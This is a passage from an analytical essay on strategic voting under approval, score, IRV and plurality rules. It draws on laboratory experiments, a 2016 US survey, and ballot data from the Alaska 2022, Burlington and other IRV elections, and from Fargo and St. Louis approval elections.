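C, the centrist, is the Condorcet winner, and a win for C pays the average voter the most. Under approval voting, C won three of the six first elections, four of the six second elections and all twelve after that. This fits Laslier's theory, in which accurate polls lead strategic approval voters to elect the Condorcet winner, although there were only six groups. Each result served as an almost perfect poll for the next election, which had the same voters and candidates. Real electorates never get to repeat an election this way, so the first elections may be a better guide to how they would vote than the last.

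Under IRV, C never won. On honest ballots, A and E each have four first choices in a group of 21, B and D have four or five, and C has between three and five, depending on two voters who are as close to C as to a neighbouring candidate. Once A and E drop out, their votes pass to B and D, leaving C with the fewest votes. The layout made this centre squeeze almost inevitable. The experiment shows how a centrist in that position fares when IRV voters are honest, but not how often centrists are in that position in real elections.

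The loss was also modest. A victory for C pays 14.76 on average and one for B or D pays 14, while one for A or E would pay 10.90. On the VSE scale used in the simulations, the results are 59% for IRV, 79% for plurality and 91% for approval voting.

### How sincere the IRV ballots were

Van der Straeten and colleagues concluded that people vote strategically when the reasoning is simple and sincerely when it is as hard as under IRV. The second claim has weaker support than the first. They did not work out the best strategic ballot under IRV, because it depends on what each voter believes about everyone else's full ranking, so it is unknown whether a strategic model would have predicted the IRV ballots better than the sincere one.

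The overall figure of 91% sincerity is also compatible with a lot of strategic voting. A ranking of five candidates contains ten pairs, so the average ballot had about one pair in the wrong order. An IRV voter who made the most familiar compromise, swapping their first and second choices, would reverse only one pair and still count as 90% sincere. The share of honest pairs also fell as the elections went on.

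The payments also didn't give most voters a strong reason to compromise on C. A voter at 14 or beyond earns four more from D than from C, and four more from C than from B. If B and D seem equally likely to win, this voter can expect to earn the same from C as from a contest between B and D. Voters on the right had a reason to compromise only if they expected B to win, as they may have after the first IRV election, which B won in all four groups.

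Dellis and Kröger tested more directly whether people vote honestly because a system is hard to game. Their 104 participants in Montreal and Quebec City each voted alongside three computerised voters, whose ballots they could see before casting their own. A participant earned $40 if candidate A won, $30 for B, $20 for C and, in elections with a fourth candidate, $10 for D. Participants first had to pass a test on how the count works. They then voted in six different elections under both IRV and the Borda count, and did each one twice.

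On the first attempt, 35.4% of the IRV ballots were the best available, compared with 49.2% under Borda. Much of the success under IRV was luck, since participants cast the same ballots 34.4% of the time in elections where those ballots were not the best choice, compared with 20.4% under Borda. So IRV's difficulty does stop people from finding good strategies, even when they know every other ballot.

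But only 20.0% of the IRV ballots were honest, while 38.5% compromised by swapping the voter's top two candidates. In the three elections where an honest ballot was best under IRV and compromising could only hurt the voter, between 36% and 57% of participants still compromised. In one of these elections, an honest ballot was also best under Borda, and 55% of participants voted honestly under Borda but only 22% did under IRV.

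These mistakes reduced participants' earnings. The average payment was $23.21 under IRV and $28.33 under Borda. Dellis and Kröger attribute about half of the gap to the ballots people chose and the rest to the counting rules. Experience helped little. Participants who had found a best ballot cast it again in the immediate repeat 92% of the time under Borda but only 62% under IRV, which suggests that many IRV participants had not known why it was good.

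Participants' average payments varied less under IRV (standard deviation $1.88) than under Borda ($5.54), which matters to those who fear that easy strategies reward savvy voters. Better numeracy helped participants find the best ballot under Borda but not under IRV, although those with a graduate degree did better than others under IRV.

Four-person elections exaggerate some of these effects. The experiment included only elections in which the participant's ballot could change the winner, and ties were common. In a city election, one voter's mistaken compromise would rarely change the result, but if a third of voters share the habit, they can eliminate a popular candidate.

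Showing participants the other ballots also makes them more likely to try to manipulate the result. Kube and Puppe, in *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?*, found surprisingly little manipulation in Borda elections, even among people who knew they had better information than others about everyone's preferences. Manipulation rose significantly only when participants also learned how the others had voted. Experiments that give full information are therefore suitable for testing whether people can work out a strategy, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many would look for one.

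### Which favourites people desert

Swapping top choices resembles what supporters of a weak candidate do under plurality, and people may carry the habit over to other rules. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, a study of two-round voting, reports that participants gathered behind leading candidates about as much under runoff as under plurality, even when sincere voting was an equilibrium only under the runoff rule. This supports the Center for Election Science's prediction that many voters will compromise out of habit under any rule.

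The habit has a limit, though. In the two-round elections of Van der Straeten and colleagues, moderate voters seldom deserted a favourite who was a strong candidate, even when doing so could have helped prevent a centre squeeze. A voter at position 7, for example, earned 19 if B won, 17 if C won and 13 if D won. A final between B and D was worth 16 on average to this voter, because each was equally likely to win. A final with C in it was worth 17, because C would beat either of them. The voter should therefore have helped C into the final at the expense of B, the voter's favourite. Moderate voters had a reason of this kind to desert their favourite in 91 cases, and they did so in only 17.

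The six R voters in the earlier example with L, C and R also had to give up a strong candidate for a more electable one. Voters in the laboratory quickly deserted candidates who had no chance, but rarely gave up one who was still in contention. If voters in real elections do the same, IRV voters will compromise more often than FairVote expects, but not often enough to prevent most centre squeezes.

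### Is approval voting easier to manipulate than plurality?

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, reached a less favourable view of approval voting. She compared plurality, approval and Borda in laboratory elections, using a "level-k" model that sorts voters by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-1 voter responds to voters who do not think strategically, a level-2 voter responds to level-1 voters, and so on.

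Participants cast best responses and sincere votes most often under plurality and least often under Borda, with approval voting in between. Butler and Lin (2020), in *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System*, report that the participants were New York University students and summarise the result as showing that plurality is less manipulable and more socially efficient than approval voting.

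Plurality can come first on both counts only if the best response was often the sincere vote, which depends on the preferences the experimenter assigns. With the five candidates of Van der Straeten and colleagues, the two diverged, and by the fourth plurality election fewer than half of the votes were sincere. Bassi's result is good evidence that approval voting does not beat plurality in every setting. It is weaker evidence about elections in which many voters prefer a candidate who cannot win, the elections that make reformers want to replace plurality. Bassi's experiment also did not include IRV or score voting.

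*Voting for Compromises*, a much larger study, reports three experiments with 5,820 participants in small, medium-sized and large electorates. Plurality and rank-order systems could lead groups to choose "egoistic options" on a wide scale, while approval voting and Borda favoured fair and efficient options and avoided extremes. The study is about dividing benefits, so it does not show how often voters were strategic, but its results make Bassi's finding on efficiency hard to generalise.

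### The American election of 2016 under four rules

Preferences in laboratory experiments are artificial, but a survey can use voters' opinions of real candidates. In the five days before the November 2016 presidential election, a polling firm asked a representative panel of Americans to vote using plurality, approval, score and IRV ballots. *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) analysed 2,347 responses. The Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, designed and commissioned the survey, and the Center's Aaron Hamlin co-wrote the paper.

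About half of the respondents chose among the four main nominees, Clinton, Trump, Johnson and Stein, and Clinton won under every rule. The other respondents chose among nine candidates, those four plus Bernie Sanders, Ted Cruz, Michael Bloomberg and two lesser-known candidates. Respondents also rated each candidate from 0 to 5 by how much they honestly wanted them to win, whatever their chances. The table gives the results for the leading three candidates on the longer list.

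| Measure | Clinton | Sanders | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 31.4% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Approval | 39.8% | 39.3% | 33.7% |
| Average score, 0 to 5 | 2.32 | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| IRV, last three candidates | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| IRV, final | 54% | out | 46% |
| Average honest rating, 0 to 5 | 2.11 | 2.35 | 1.77 |

Sanders had the highest honest rating and, by those ratings, would have beaten each rival one-on-one, including Clinton by 54% to 46%. He won under score voting, statistically tied with Clinton under approval voting, and was eliminated in third place under IRV.

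Strategic voting did not cause that elimination. When Igersheim and colleagues derived IRV ballots from the honest ratings, Sanders still finished third, with 31% to Trump's 34% and Clinton's 35%. He lost much as a centrist would, because more people liked him than ranked him first. His elimination may not have been a failure of IRV, though, because Clinton beat him head-to-head by 51% to 49% on the IRV ballots that respondents actually cast, which had room for three names.

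Sanders had also lost his party's primary months earlier and was not facing a general-election campaign. The researchers acknowledge that parties, candidates and voters would behave differently under a different official rule, so the survey results cannot show who would have become president.

### Little strategy, even under plurality

The researchers used the honest ratings to look for insincere votes. On the longer list, 5.2% of respondents voted under plurality for someone they had not rated highest, and 4.4% ranked such a candidate first under IRV. Among those who preferred Sanders to Clinton, 3.8% voted for Clinton under plurality and 3.9% ranked her first under IRV.

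The survey's low rate of strategic voting under IRV is weak evidence that voters rank honestly, because respondents also rarely voted strategically under plurality. Plurality gives supporters of trailing candidates the clearest reason to compromise, and laboratory voters learned to do so within a few elections. Survey respondents probably compromised less because nothing depended on their answers.

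Comparing the whole IRV ballot with the ratings shows more differences. In the nine-candidate group, 24.7% of respondents did not rank their three best-rated candidates in order of rating. More than half of these cases involved minor candidates. Only 4.3% of respondents moved Clinton or Trump in a way that made strategic sense, and 2.0% put the one they disliked among their top three, apparently believing this would count against that candidate.

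Approval ballots are harder to classify as strategic or honest, because a ballot can be both. The obvious strategy was to approve whichever of Clinton and Trump the voter preferred, and not the other. About 94% of respondents choosing among four candidates and 81% of those choosing among nine did this, but nearly all of their ballots were also honest. Most of the other respondents approved neither front-runner, giving up their influence on the main contest to express an opinion. The leader rule never recommends this.

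Among respondents with four candidates to choose from, 74% approved only one, as did 49% of those with nine. With four candidates, a Clinton or Trump supporter had no strategic reason to approve anyone else, and a Gallup poll that year found that two thirds of Americans did not know who Johnson and Stein were. Both facts could help explain what FairVote might see as the bullet voting it predicts.

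### The use of middle grades

The respondents did not confine their grades to the top and bottom of the scale, as the theory of exaggeration predicts strategic score voters in a large electorate will do. The table shows how they distributed their grades on the score ballot and in the honest ratings.

| Question | Candidates | Grade 0 | Grades 1 to 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score ballot | 4 | 39.9% | 45.0% | 15.1% |
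| Honest rating | 4 | 49.9% | 33.7% | 16.4% |
| Score ballot | 9 | 39.6% | 48.2% | 12.2% |
| Honest rating | 9 | 54.5% | 33.1% | 12.4% |

Almost half of all grades on the score ballots were in the middle, a larger share than in the honest ratings. The two scales had different endpoints, so this doesn't show that score voting makes people more moderate. The ballot ran from "worse" to "better", while the rating ran from not wanting a candidate elected to wanting it very much. Someone can consider a candidate slightly better than the worst and still not want them elected at all.

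Igersheim and colleagues found some signs of exaggeration. Respondents tended to give a candidate a higher score than their honest rating, and the increase was larger when the candidate belonged to the same camp as their favourite. Among people who had not given Trump the top rating, his score was on average 0.29 points higher than his rating. Among those in this group who had given Cruz the top rating, the difference was 0.52 points. Clinton supporters raised Sanders's score in the same way. Voters in a Burr dilemma do the opposite, but these respondents had no campaign telling them to hold back support, because no office was at stake.

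The survey shows that many Americans are willing to use middle grades when no one has given them a reason not to, but not how long this would last once parties began advising their supporters.

### French voters and unofficial ballots

French researchers have run similar tests alongside presidential elections since 2002, inviting voters to fill in approval or graded ballots as well as the official one. Igersheim and colleagues report that participants approved on average 3.15 of 16 candidates in 2002, 2.23 of 12 in 2007, 2.63 of 10 in 2012 and 2.42 of 11 in 2017. Between 11% and 26% approved only one, far fewer than in the American survey. The researchers suggest that this is because the French are used to first rounds with several serious candidates. Bullet voting therefore seems to depend on a country's political habits as well as on the approval ballot.

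Voters in these tests understood both kinds of ballot easily and slightly preferred grading to approving. But the participants were not a cross-section of the electorate. *Approval with Runoff* (2022) uses the 2017 polls, which had about 1,000 participants in each of several cities. In Strasbourg, 35% of participants said they had voted for the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon, compared with 20% of voters nationwide. An online version in 2017 collected 20,076 approval ballots and 5,796 rankings, which *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) reweights to match the official result. Reweighting corrects the balance between parties, but the volunteers may still be unusually interested in voting methods or unusually keen to show what a new ballot can express.

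*Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025), a newer French study, has the same difficulty with ranked ballots. In it, 2,838 volunteers and a representative sample of 895 people ranked party lists. The study classes a large majority as presumably sincere, but adds that the ranking rules were new to participants, who would have struggled to find a strategy. Voters get used to a new rule after a few elections, so unfamiliarity protects against strategic voting for less time than a rule that stays hard to exploit.

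Researchers can give votes real consequences by holding contests over something smaller than public office. In *Vote to Give* (Liu 2024), charities competed in five weekly votes for $500 each. Participants were randomly assigned to vote by plurality, by IRV or on a ranked ballot of which only the first choices counted. The third group lets researchers separate the effect of ranking candidates from the effect of transferring votes. After contests that divided people along political lines, IRV voters were 11 percentage points more likely than plurality voters to take part again, while those whose lower rankings did not count behaved like plurality voters. The contests did not include approval or score voting. A test with real prizes would be especially useful for those systems because survey respondents have little reason to bullet vote or exaggerate.

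## Instant-runoff elections: strategic behaviour and results

More is at stake in IRV elections for public office than in laboratory or survey elections. Many American jurisdictions also publish an anonymous record of every ballot, which researchers can use to repeat the count, work out who would have won each one-on-one contest and see how many voters left candidates unranked. The official round-by-round results are not enough for this because they omit the second choices of voters whose favourite reached the final, as Clelland (2023) points out in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*.

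McCune and Wilson looked at American three-candidate contests in which nobody had more than 70% of first choices, and found that typically about 35% of voters ranked only one candidate. Such a ballot shows no preference between the other two, so researchers leave it out when they compare them. Ranking only one candidate does nothing to protect that candidate, because under instant-runoff a voter's lower rankings cannot hurt the candidates ranked above them (later-no-harm).

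We also cannot tell from the record whether a ranking was sincere, because a voter who compromises looks the same as a real supporter of the compromise candidate. If enough voters compromise to elect a Condorcet winner who would otherwise have lost, the count looks ordinary. Studies of how often the Condorcet winner lost therefore miss these cases.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska held its first statewide IRV election on 16 August 2022, to replace Don Young, a member of the US House of Representatives who had died. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin. Clelland's tabulation gives these totals:

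| First choice | Voters | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 |
| Begich | 53,810 | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 |

Begich had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner: he would have beaten Palin head-to-head by 101,217 to 63,618 and Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451. Because Palin reached the final round, officials never counted her supporters' second choices.

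Those supporters could have elected Begich. He trailed Palin by 5,163 first choices, and each voter who switched from her to him would have narrowed the gap by two. If 2,582 (about one in 13) of the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had switched, he would have led her by 56,392 to 56,391, she would have been eliminated, and he would have beaten Peltola. The strategy was also safe in Slinko and White's sense, since Begich would still have won if all 34,049 had switched.

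The same voters could have elected Begich by staying at home, although this would have taken 5,164 of them. Peltola could also have lost by gaining first-choice votes. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) that if 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won.

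### Could Palin's supporters have known?

Graham-Squire and McCune examined 182 American elections and think this is the only one in which voters might have worked out that they should compromise. There were only three candidates, and Palin was a polarising national figure who could be expected to lose to the more moderate Peltola in the final round. But Palin's supporters also had to believe that Begich would beat Peltola, which he would have done with only 52.5% of the vote. They would have been abandoning the Republican with more first-choice votes, and voters in laboratory experiments rarely abandon a favourite who still has a chance of winning.

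They had another chance in November, when the same three candidates stood again, along with a Libertarian, Chris Bye, who received less than 2%. By then voters knew the actual result from August, which was better information than a poll. Palin again led Begich on first choices, by 68,330 to 62,505. Her share of the two Republicans' combined first choices was 52.3% in August and 52.2% in November. Peltola beat her in the final round with 55% of the vote.

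Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that few voters reacted strategically. The totals support this, although turnout was 40% higher and some people may have switched in opposite directions. Compromising would have achieved nothing, because Peltola's support had grown and she would have beaten Begich with 55.4%. Palin's supporters could not have been sure of that beforehand, and the August ballots suggested that Begich would beat Peltola.

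Second choices changed much more. Between August and November, the share of Begich's supporters who ranked Palin second rose from 50% to 67%, while the share who ranked Peltola second fell from 29% to 12%. The share of Peltola's supporters who ranked neither Republican rose from 31% to 51%.

### The August ballots under other rules

Clelland estimated who would have won in August under approval voting and under STAR. For approval voting, Clelland assumed that all voters approve their first choice, none approve their third, and some of those who ranked a second choice also approve that candidate. If voters approve only their first choice, Peltola wins. Second approvals would mostly help Begich, whom 81,456 voters ranked second, compared with 31,698 for Palin and 19,119 for Peltola.

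If each candidate's supporters are equally willing to approve a second choice, Begich overtakes Peltola once just over 35% of voters with a second choice approve that choice. Clelland puts this threshold at 1.36 approvals per ballot and thinks voters would probably not have reached it, because voters in three-candidate approval primaries in St. Louis in 2021 averaged only 1.1 or 1.2. But the 1.36 figure leaves out the 56,309 people who ranked only one candidate, and including them lowers the threshold to about 1.25. Peltola is still the more likely winner on this model, but less clearly than Clelland's comparison suggests.

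The result could have depended on the polls. Suppose everyone had followed Laslier's leader rule and set their approval cutoff next to the expected winner. If they expected Peltola to win and Palin to come second, Peltola would get 91,266 approvals, Begich 87,859 and Palin 86,026. If they expected Begich to come second instead, Peltola would fall to 79,451 and Begich would win. Another accurate poll would have corrected the first forecast by showing Begich in second place.

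Clelland did not model score voting, but its outcome can be estimated from the same ballots. If voters give their favourite 5 points and their last choice 0, Begich wins when second choices receive more than 1.76 points on average. That is 35% of the maximum score, the same proportion as the approval threshold.

Under STAR, Clelland finds that Begich would almost certainly have won, because he only had to reach the runoff, where he would have beaten either opponent. But the model assumes that everyone gives their second choice at least one star, which rules out burying. If each second choice gets two stars, Begich has 431,962 stars, Peltola 417,233 and Palin 358,261. If 36,851 of the Peltola supporters who ranked Begich second had cut him to zero, Palin would have taken his place in the runoff and Peltola would have won. That is more than three quarters of those supporters, and 14 times the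 number of Palin supporters needed for the compromise under IRV.

### Burlington, 2009

The mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, had gone wrong in the same way 13 years earlier. When three candidates remained, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,297 votes, the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss had 2,982 and the Democrat Andy Montroll had 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. The ballots that Graham-Squire and McCune reproduce show that Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668.

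Wright's supporters could have elected Montroll if 372 of the 1,513 who ranked Montroll second had ranked him first. This is about one in four, a much larger share than in Alaska. They also had less reason to try, because Wright led on first choices and lost the final round by only 250 votes.

Burlington repealed IRV after this election and went back to plurality voting. It has since readopted ranked ballots, and *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) includes elections held there in 2023.

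Some people will dispute that Begich and Montroll should have won. McCune and Wilson point out that, with three candidates, a Condorcet winner loses under IRV only if that candidate has the fewest first-choice votes. They doubt that voters would often accept such a winner.

### How often IRV elections go wrong

Graham-Squire and McCune searched the ballots from 182 elections for seven problems. The elections took place between 2004 and 2022, and none had a majority winner in the first round.

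| Problem | Elections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner lost | 2 | 1.1% |
| Removing losing candidates would change the winner | 3 | 1.6% |
| The winner could have lost by gaining support | 3 | 1.6% |
| A loser could have won by losing support | 2 | 1.1% |
| Some voters would have done better by ranking fewer candidates or staying at home | 1 | 0.5% |
| Some voters could have gained by compromising | 7 | 3.8% |
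| The winner finished with less than half of all ballots cast | 95 | 52% |

All the problems in the rows above the last one occurred in just eight elections. The shares would be even smaller if the study had included elections with a first-round majority. Graham-Squire and McCune say there were at least 100 of these.

Larger collections of elections confirm that a Condorcet winner almost always exists. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found one in all but two of 538 American ranked elections, 510 of which were for political office, and in all 328 of their Australian elections. McCune and Wilson add two elections from 2021 in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner: a mayoral race in Hunters Hill, Australia, and a council election for several seats in Moab, Utah. Moab brings the known American cases to at least three in about two decades.

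This is far below the 9% of elections that were centre squeezes in Quinn's simulations. His simulated elections all had six candidates, whereas many American elections have a majority winner or only two strong candidates. Some voters may also have compromised undetected, although Alaska's November 2022 election gives little reason to think that many do.

IRV also compares well with other ranked rules. Fox and Bruyns recounted 421 American elections under five versions of the Borda count and found that voters could have gained by compromising in 10% to 20% of them. IMD's *New Report and Interactive Website* describes a study of about 4,000 ranked elections, roughly half political, in which IRV and Condorcet methods performed best. Neither study shows how IRV compares with approval or score voting, and people might have filled in their ballots differently under another rule.

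One common anomaly is the "reinforcement paradox", in which the ballots could be divided into two piles so that the same losing candidate would win both. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, found that this was possible in 86 of 352 elections, or 24%. The rate is so high because they counted an election if any division produced the paradox, and a random division would almost never do so. The paradox gives voters no strategy to use, but it means that officials cannot work out the overall winner from the winners of separately counted precincts.

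Fox and Bruyns object to treating the other paradoxes as harmless just because nobody would plan them. Voters change their minds for ordinary reasons, such as a debate or a scandal, and ballots record only their opinions on election day. In Alaska, 6,000 people who had intended to rank Peltola first and Palin second might have decided in the last week to rank only Palin. Peltola would then have won because she lost their support, and nobody could tell from the ballots. This possibility is a reason to worry about fairness under IRV even if no one votes strategically.

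### Opportunities that were hard to use

In some of these elections, a pushover strategy would have worked. In the 2020 election for San Francisco's District 7 supervisor, Joel Engardio had 14,119 votes when three candidates remained, Myrna Melgar had 11,652 and Vilaska Nguyen had 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated and Melgar won. Graham-Squire and McCune show that Engardio would have won if 800 of his supporters had ranked Nguyen first, because Melgar would then have been eliminated instead of Nguyen.

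According to their table of ballots, Engardio would have won only if between 798 and 802 voters had switched. With fewer, Nguyen would still have dropped out, and with 803, Engardio and Nguyen would have tied in the final.

The 3,316 voters who ranked Engardio first and Nguyen second had an easier option. If between 804 and 2,466 of them had ranked Nguyen first, Nguyen would have won, a result these voters preferred to a victory for Melgar. This fits Graham-Squire and McCune's definition of a missed compromise, but their list of seven does not include it. They warn that their program is not guaranteed to find every paradox.

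An even smaller group could have changed the 2022 school board election in Oakland's District 4. Nick Resnick led with 10,015 votes, followed by Mike Hutchinson with 8,227 and Pecolia Manigo with 8,190. Manigo was eliminated, 37 votes behind Hutchinson. The county first declared Resnick the winner because of a counting error, then announced that Hutchinson had won by 256 votes. According to the ballots in Fox and Bruyns, if between 38 and 299 of Resnick's supporters had ranked Manigo first, Hutchinson would have been eliminated and Resnick would have won. If 300 or more had done so, Manigo would have won.

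This election had no Condorcet winner, because Hutchinson beat Resnick, Resnick beat Manigo and Manigo beat Hutchinson. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune, 2021) identifies the Minneapolis race as the first known American political election without a Condorcet winner. A coalition could change the result of such an election under approval and score voting as well.

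Compromising can also depend on the right number of voters doing it. In the 2008 contest for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, Pat McCarthy narrowly beat Shawn Bunney in the final round. Bunney's supporters could have elected a third candidate, Goings, whom many of them preferred to McCarthy, but only if between about 14,800 and 26,500 of them had switched to Goings. If more had switched, Bunney would have been eliminated instead of McCarthy, and McCarthy would still have won. They would also have had to abandon the candidate with the most first choices before knowing that he would lose. Graham-Squire and McCune reasonably doubt that voters would make such calculations.

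### Advice from candidates and parties

Campaigns are better placed than individual voters to find a useful strategy. In *Simpler Than You Think*, Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2026) calculated the fewest added ballots that losing candidates would have needed to win 110 recent contests in New York, Alaska and Portland. For additions of up to 20% of the vote, the range they could analyse reliably, the most efficient strategy was always to add votes for the losing candidate rather than to help a weak rival knock out a strong one.

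This suggests that campaigns should usually concentrate on turning out their own supporters, but it does not rule out compromising. In Alaska in August 2022, Begich could have won with 5,164 more supporters, or if half that number of Palin's supporters had switched to him. A study of added ballots can detect only the first of these routes. The result also may not hold for every kind of contest, because Deshpande and co-authors had earlier found, using polls for the 2024 Republican presidential primaries, that backing rivals was often the best strategy.

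The most visible advice in American IRV campaigns is to rank more candidates. Before New York's Democratic mayoral primary in June 2025, Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander endorsed each other and asked their supporters to rank the other second. The campaigns were coordinating strategically, but supporters could follow the advice without demoting their favourite, and only those who preferred someone else in second place would have to vote insincerely to do so.

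Such advice can still decide an election. In Alaska, 11,290 of Begich's supporters ranked nobody else in August, and Peltola won the final by 5,240 votes. If 5,241 of those supporters had ranked Palin second, she would have won. Palin's campaign could therefore have gained by persuading Begich's supporters to complete their ballots. Republicans could also have held the seat by asking 2,582 of Palin's supporters to put Begich first, but only those who cared more about the party than about Palin would have suggested this, because she would have lost. The November figures show movement towards complete ballots among Begich's supporters, but almost none from Palin to Begich.

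Incomplete ballots rarely matter this much. Deshpande and colleagues estimate that filling in the missing rankings could plausibly have changed the winner in only three of their 110 contests. They also cite research by Simmons and Waterbury in which ranked ballots made people less certain how to choose and produced voters who seemed "neither sincere nor strategic". Similarly, many participants in Dellis and Kröger's laboratory elections compromised even though it could only hurt them.

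Australian parties give more detailed advice, handing out how-to-vote cards that suggest a ranking of all the candidates with the party's own at the top. The order below that may reflect a deal with another party as much as a political preference. If the party's candidate is eliminated, a supporter who followed the card may help to elect someone they would not have chosen. This may be why some parties' own voters have punished them for tactical cards, as Berker and colleagues mention.

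Santucci (2021), in *Variants of Ranked-Choice Voting from a Strategic Perspective*, explains that party leaders care so much about lower rankings because voters may rank candidates across party lines. One party's supporters may then help elect another party's candidate, or a winner may owe the seat to voters from the other side. Australian electoral law has at various times helped parties prevent this by requiring a minimum number of rankings or letting voters accept a ready-made list. Santucci notes that only Australia has used IRV for legislative elections over many decades without repealing it.

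American parties have had less control over rankings. In Pierce County, most voters ranked their own party's candidates in the partisan races of 2008, but an independent won a nonpartisan race held on the same day. Santucci reports that leaders of both parties organised the repeal of IRV a year later. They were reacting to a result they disliked, but sincere voting could have produced it.

From 1913 to 1919, Cleveland used a different ranked-ballot rule, Bucklin voting, which adds lower choices to candidates' totals without eliminating anyone, so a voter's second choice can help defeat their first. Santucci quotes an observer who wrote in 1922 that independent voters' lower choices tended to add to the party candidates' totals, while regular party voters contributed nothing to the independents.

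## Approval and score voting in real elections

FairVote expects approval voters to behave much as Cleveland's regular party voters did when they gave no lower choices to independents. The best evidence on whether they do so in public elections comes from Fargo, North Dakota, which used approval voting from 2020 to 2024, and St. Louis, Missouri, which began using it in 2021. In each city's latest mayoral contest under approval voting, most voters seem to have approved only one candidate, but their ballots don't show how many did so for strategic reasons.

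### Fargo, 2020 to 2024

Fargo adopted approval voting because candidates were winning with small shares of the vote. In 2016, eleven people ran for two seats on the city commission, and the winners received 16% and 15% of all votes cast. Each voter had two votes, so these figures understate the winners' support. In testimony printed in the North Dakota Legislature's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), Whitney Oxendahl, who collected signatures for the reform, gave the shares as 30.4% and 28.1%, apparently of ballots. A city task force also considered IRV. According to MPR News' *Vote for everyone you like* (2022), task force member Jed Limke thought IRV was too complicated after struggling to explain it. He led the campaign for approval voting, which 63.5% of voters backed in November 2018.

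Campaigners and journalists then reported the first results wrongly. State officials published each candidate's share of all approvals, which can fall when voters approve more candidates. Campaigners instead divided each candidate's approvals by a preliminary count of 18,805 ballots, which gave both winners in 2020 more than 50%. *Approval voting in Fargo* (2024), published by Institute H21, a Czech organization that promotes its own multiple-vote method, found that the true count was 23,819, so the winners had 44% and 42%. These percentages slightly understate support among those who voted in the race, because the corrected count includes people who skipped it.

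| Election | To be chosen | Candidates | Approvals per ballot | Top two candidates' approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission, 2020 | 2 members | – | 1.8 | 44%, 42% |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 1 mayor | 7 | 1.37 | 56%, 28% |
| Fargo commission, 2022 | 2 members | 15 | 2.90 | 40%, 37% |
| Fargo commission, 2024 | 2 members | 7 | 2.2 | 46.3%, 44.5% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 | 2 finalists | 4 | 1.56 | 57.0%, 46.4% |
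| St. Louis mayor, 2025 | 2 finalists | 4 | 1.40 | 68.2%, 33.2% |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 | 2 finalists | 3 | 1.23 | 49.6%, 48.0% |

The averages for 2020 and 2022 come from *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election* (Raleigh, 2020) and *Fargo's Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly* (Hamlin, 2022), both of which the Center for Election Science corrected after Institute H21 contacted it. The percentages for 2022 are estimates based on about 17,500 ballots, which is the 23,950 approvals in the mayoral race divided by the average of 1.37 per ballot. Mayor Tim Mahoney received 9,755 of those approvals. The 2024 figures are from approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024), and Institute H21's correction does not cover that year.

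The number of seats affects whether a bullet vote makes sense. In a single-seat election, approving a second candidate can cause the voter's favourite to lose. With two seats, both candidates can win, so the second approval hurts the favourite only if the two are competing for the last seat. Fargo's voters used on average 1.6 of the two votes they each had in the two-seat plurality election of 2018, so the average of 1.8 approvals in 2020 was only a small increase. *Heuristics and Voting Behavior in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* reports an experiment in which participants changed their strategies with the number of winners.

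The 2022 mayoral race is the better test of bullet voting because only one candidate could win. If nobody left that race blank, an average of 1.37 approvals means that at least 63% of voters approved just one of the seven candidates. Blank ballots would lower this minimum. FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting* cites a poll in which 60% of respondents said they voted for only one candidate.

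Some candidates discussed bullet voting openly. When Mahoney announced that he was running again, he said he would "probably bet that every candidate says just vote once". Shannon Roers Jones, who came third, warned that voting for more candidates dilutes a vote's impact. Denise Kolpack, who finished first of 15 in the commission race, told legislators that she had instead asked people who liked something they heard about her to add her to their list. Limke noticed canvassers handing out information about more than one candidate. Kolpack's approach suits a contest with two seats and many candidates, where many voters are willing to approve an additional candidate.

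Smith (2022), in *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV*, replied that "vote once" was good advice only for some people. Supporters of Mahoney or of Arlette Preston, the runner-up, could sensibly approve only one candidate. But a voter who liked Hukun Dabar best and Mahoney second would have given up almost all influence by approving only Dabar, who had no realistic chance of winning. This reasoning follows the leader rule and is sound.

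Smith's evidence that Fargo's voters followed such reasoning is much weaker. He estimated that strategic voters would approve 1.4 to 1.9 candidates on average, and he had a Fargo average of 1.59. The corrected average, 1.37, is just below his range. Even an average within that range wouldn't show whether the voters who approved two candidates were the ones who had a reason to.

### St. Louis and the second round

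St. Louis adopted approval voting in November 2020 with 68% of the vote, but only for the first round. All candidates run in a nonpartisan primary in March, and the two with the most approvals meet in a runoff in April.

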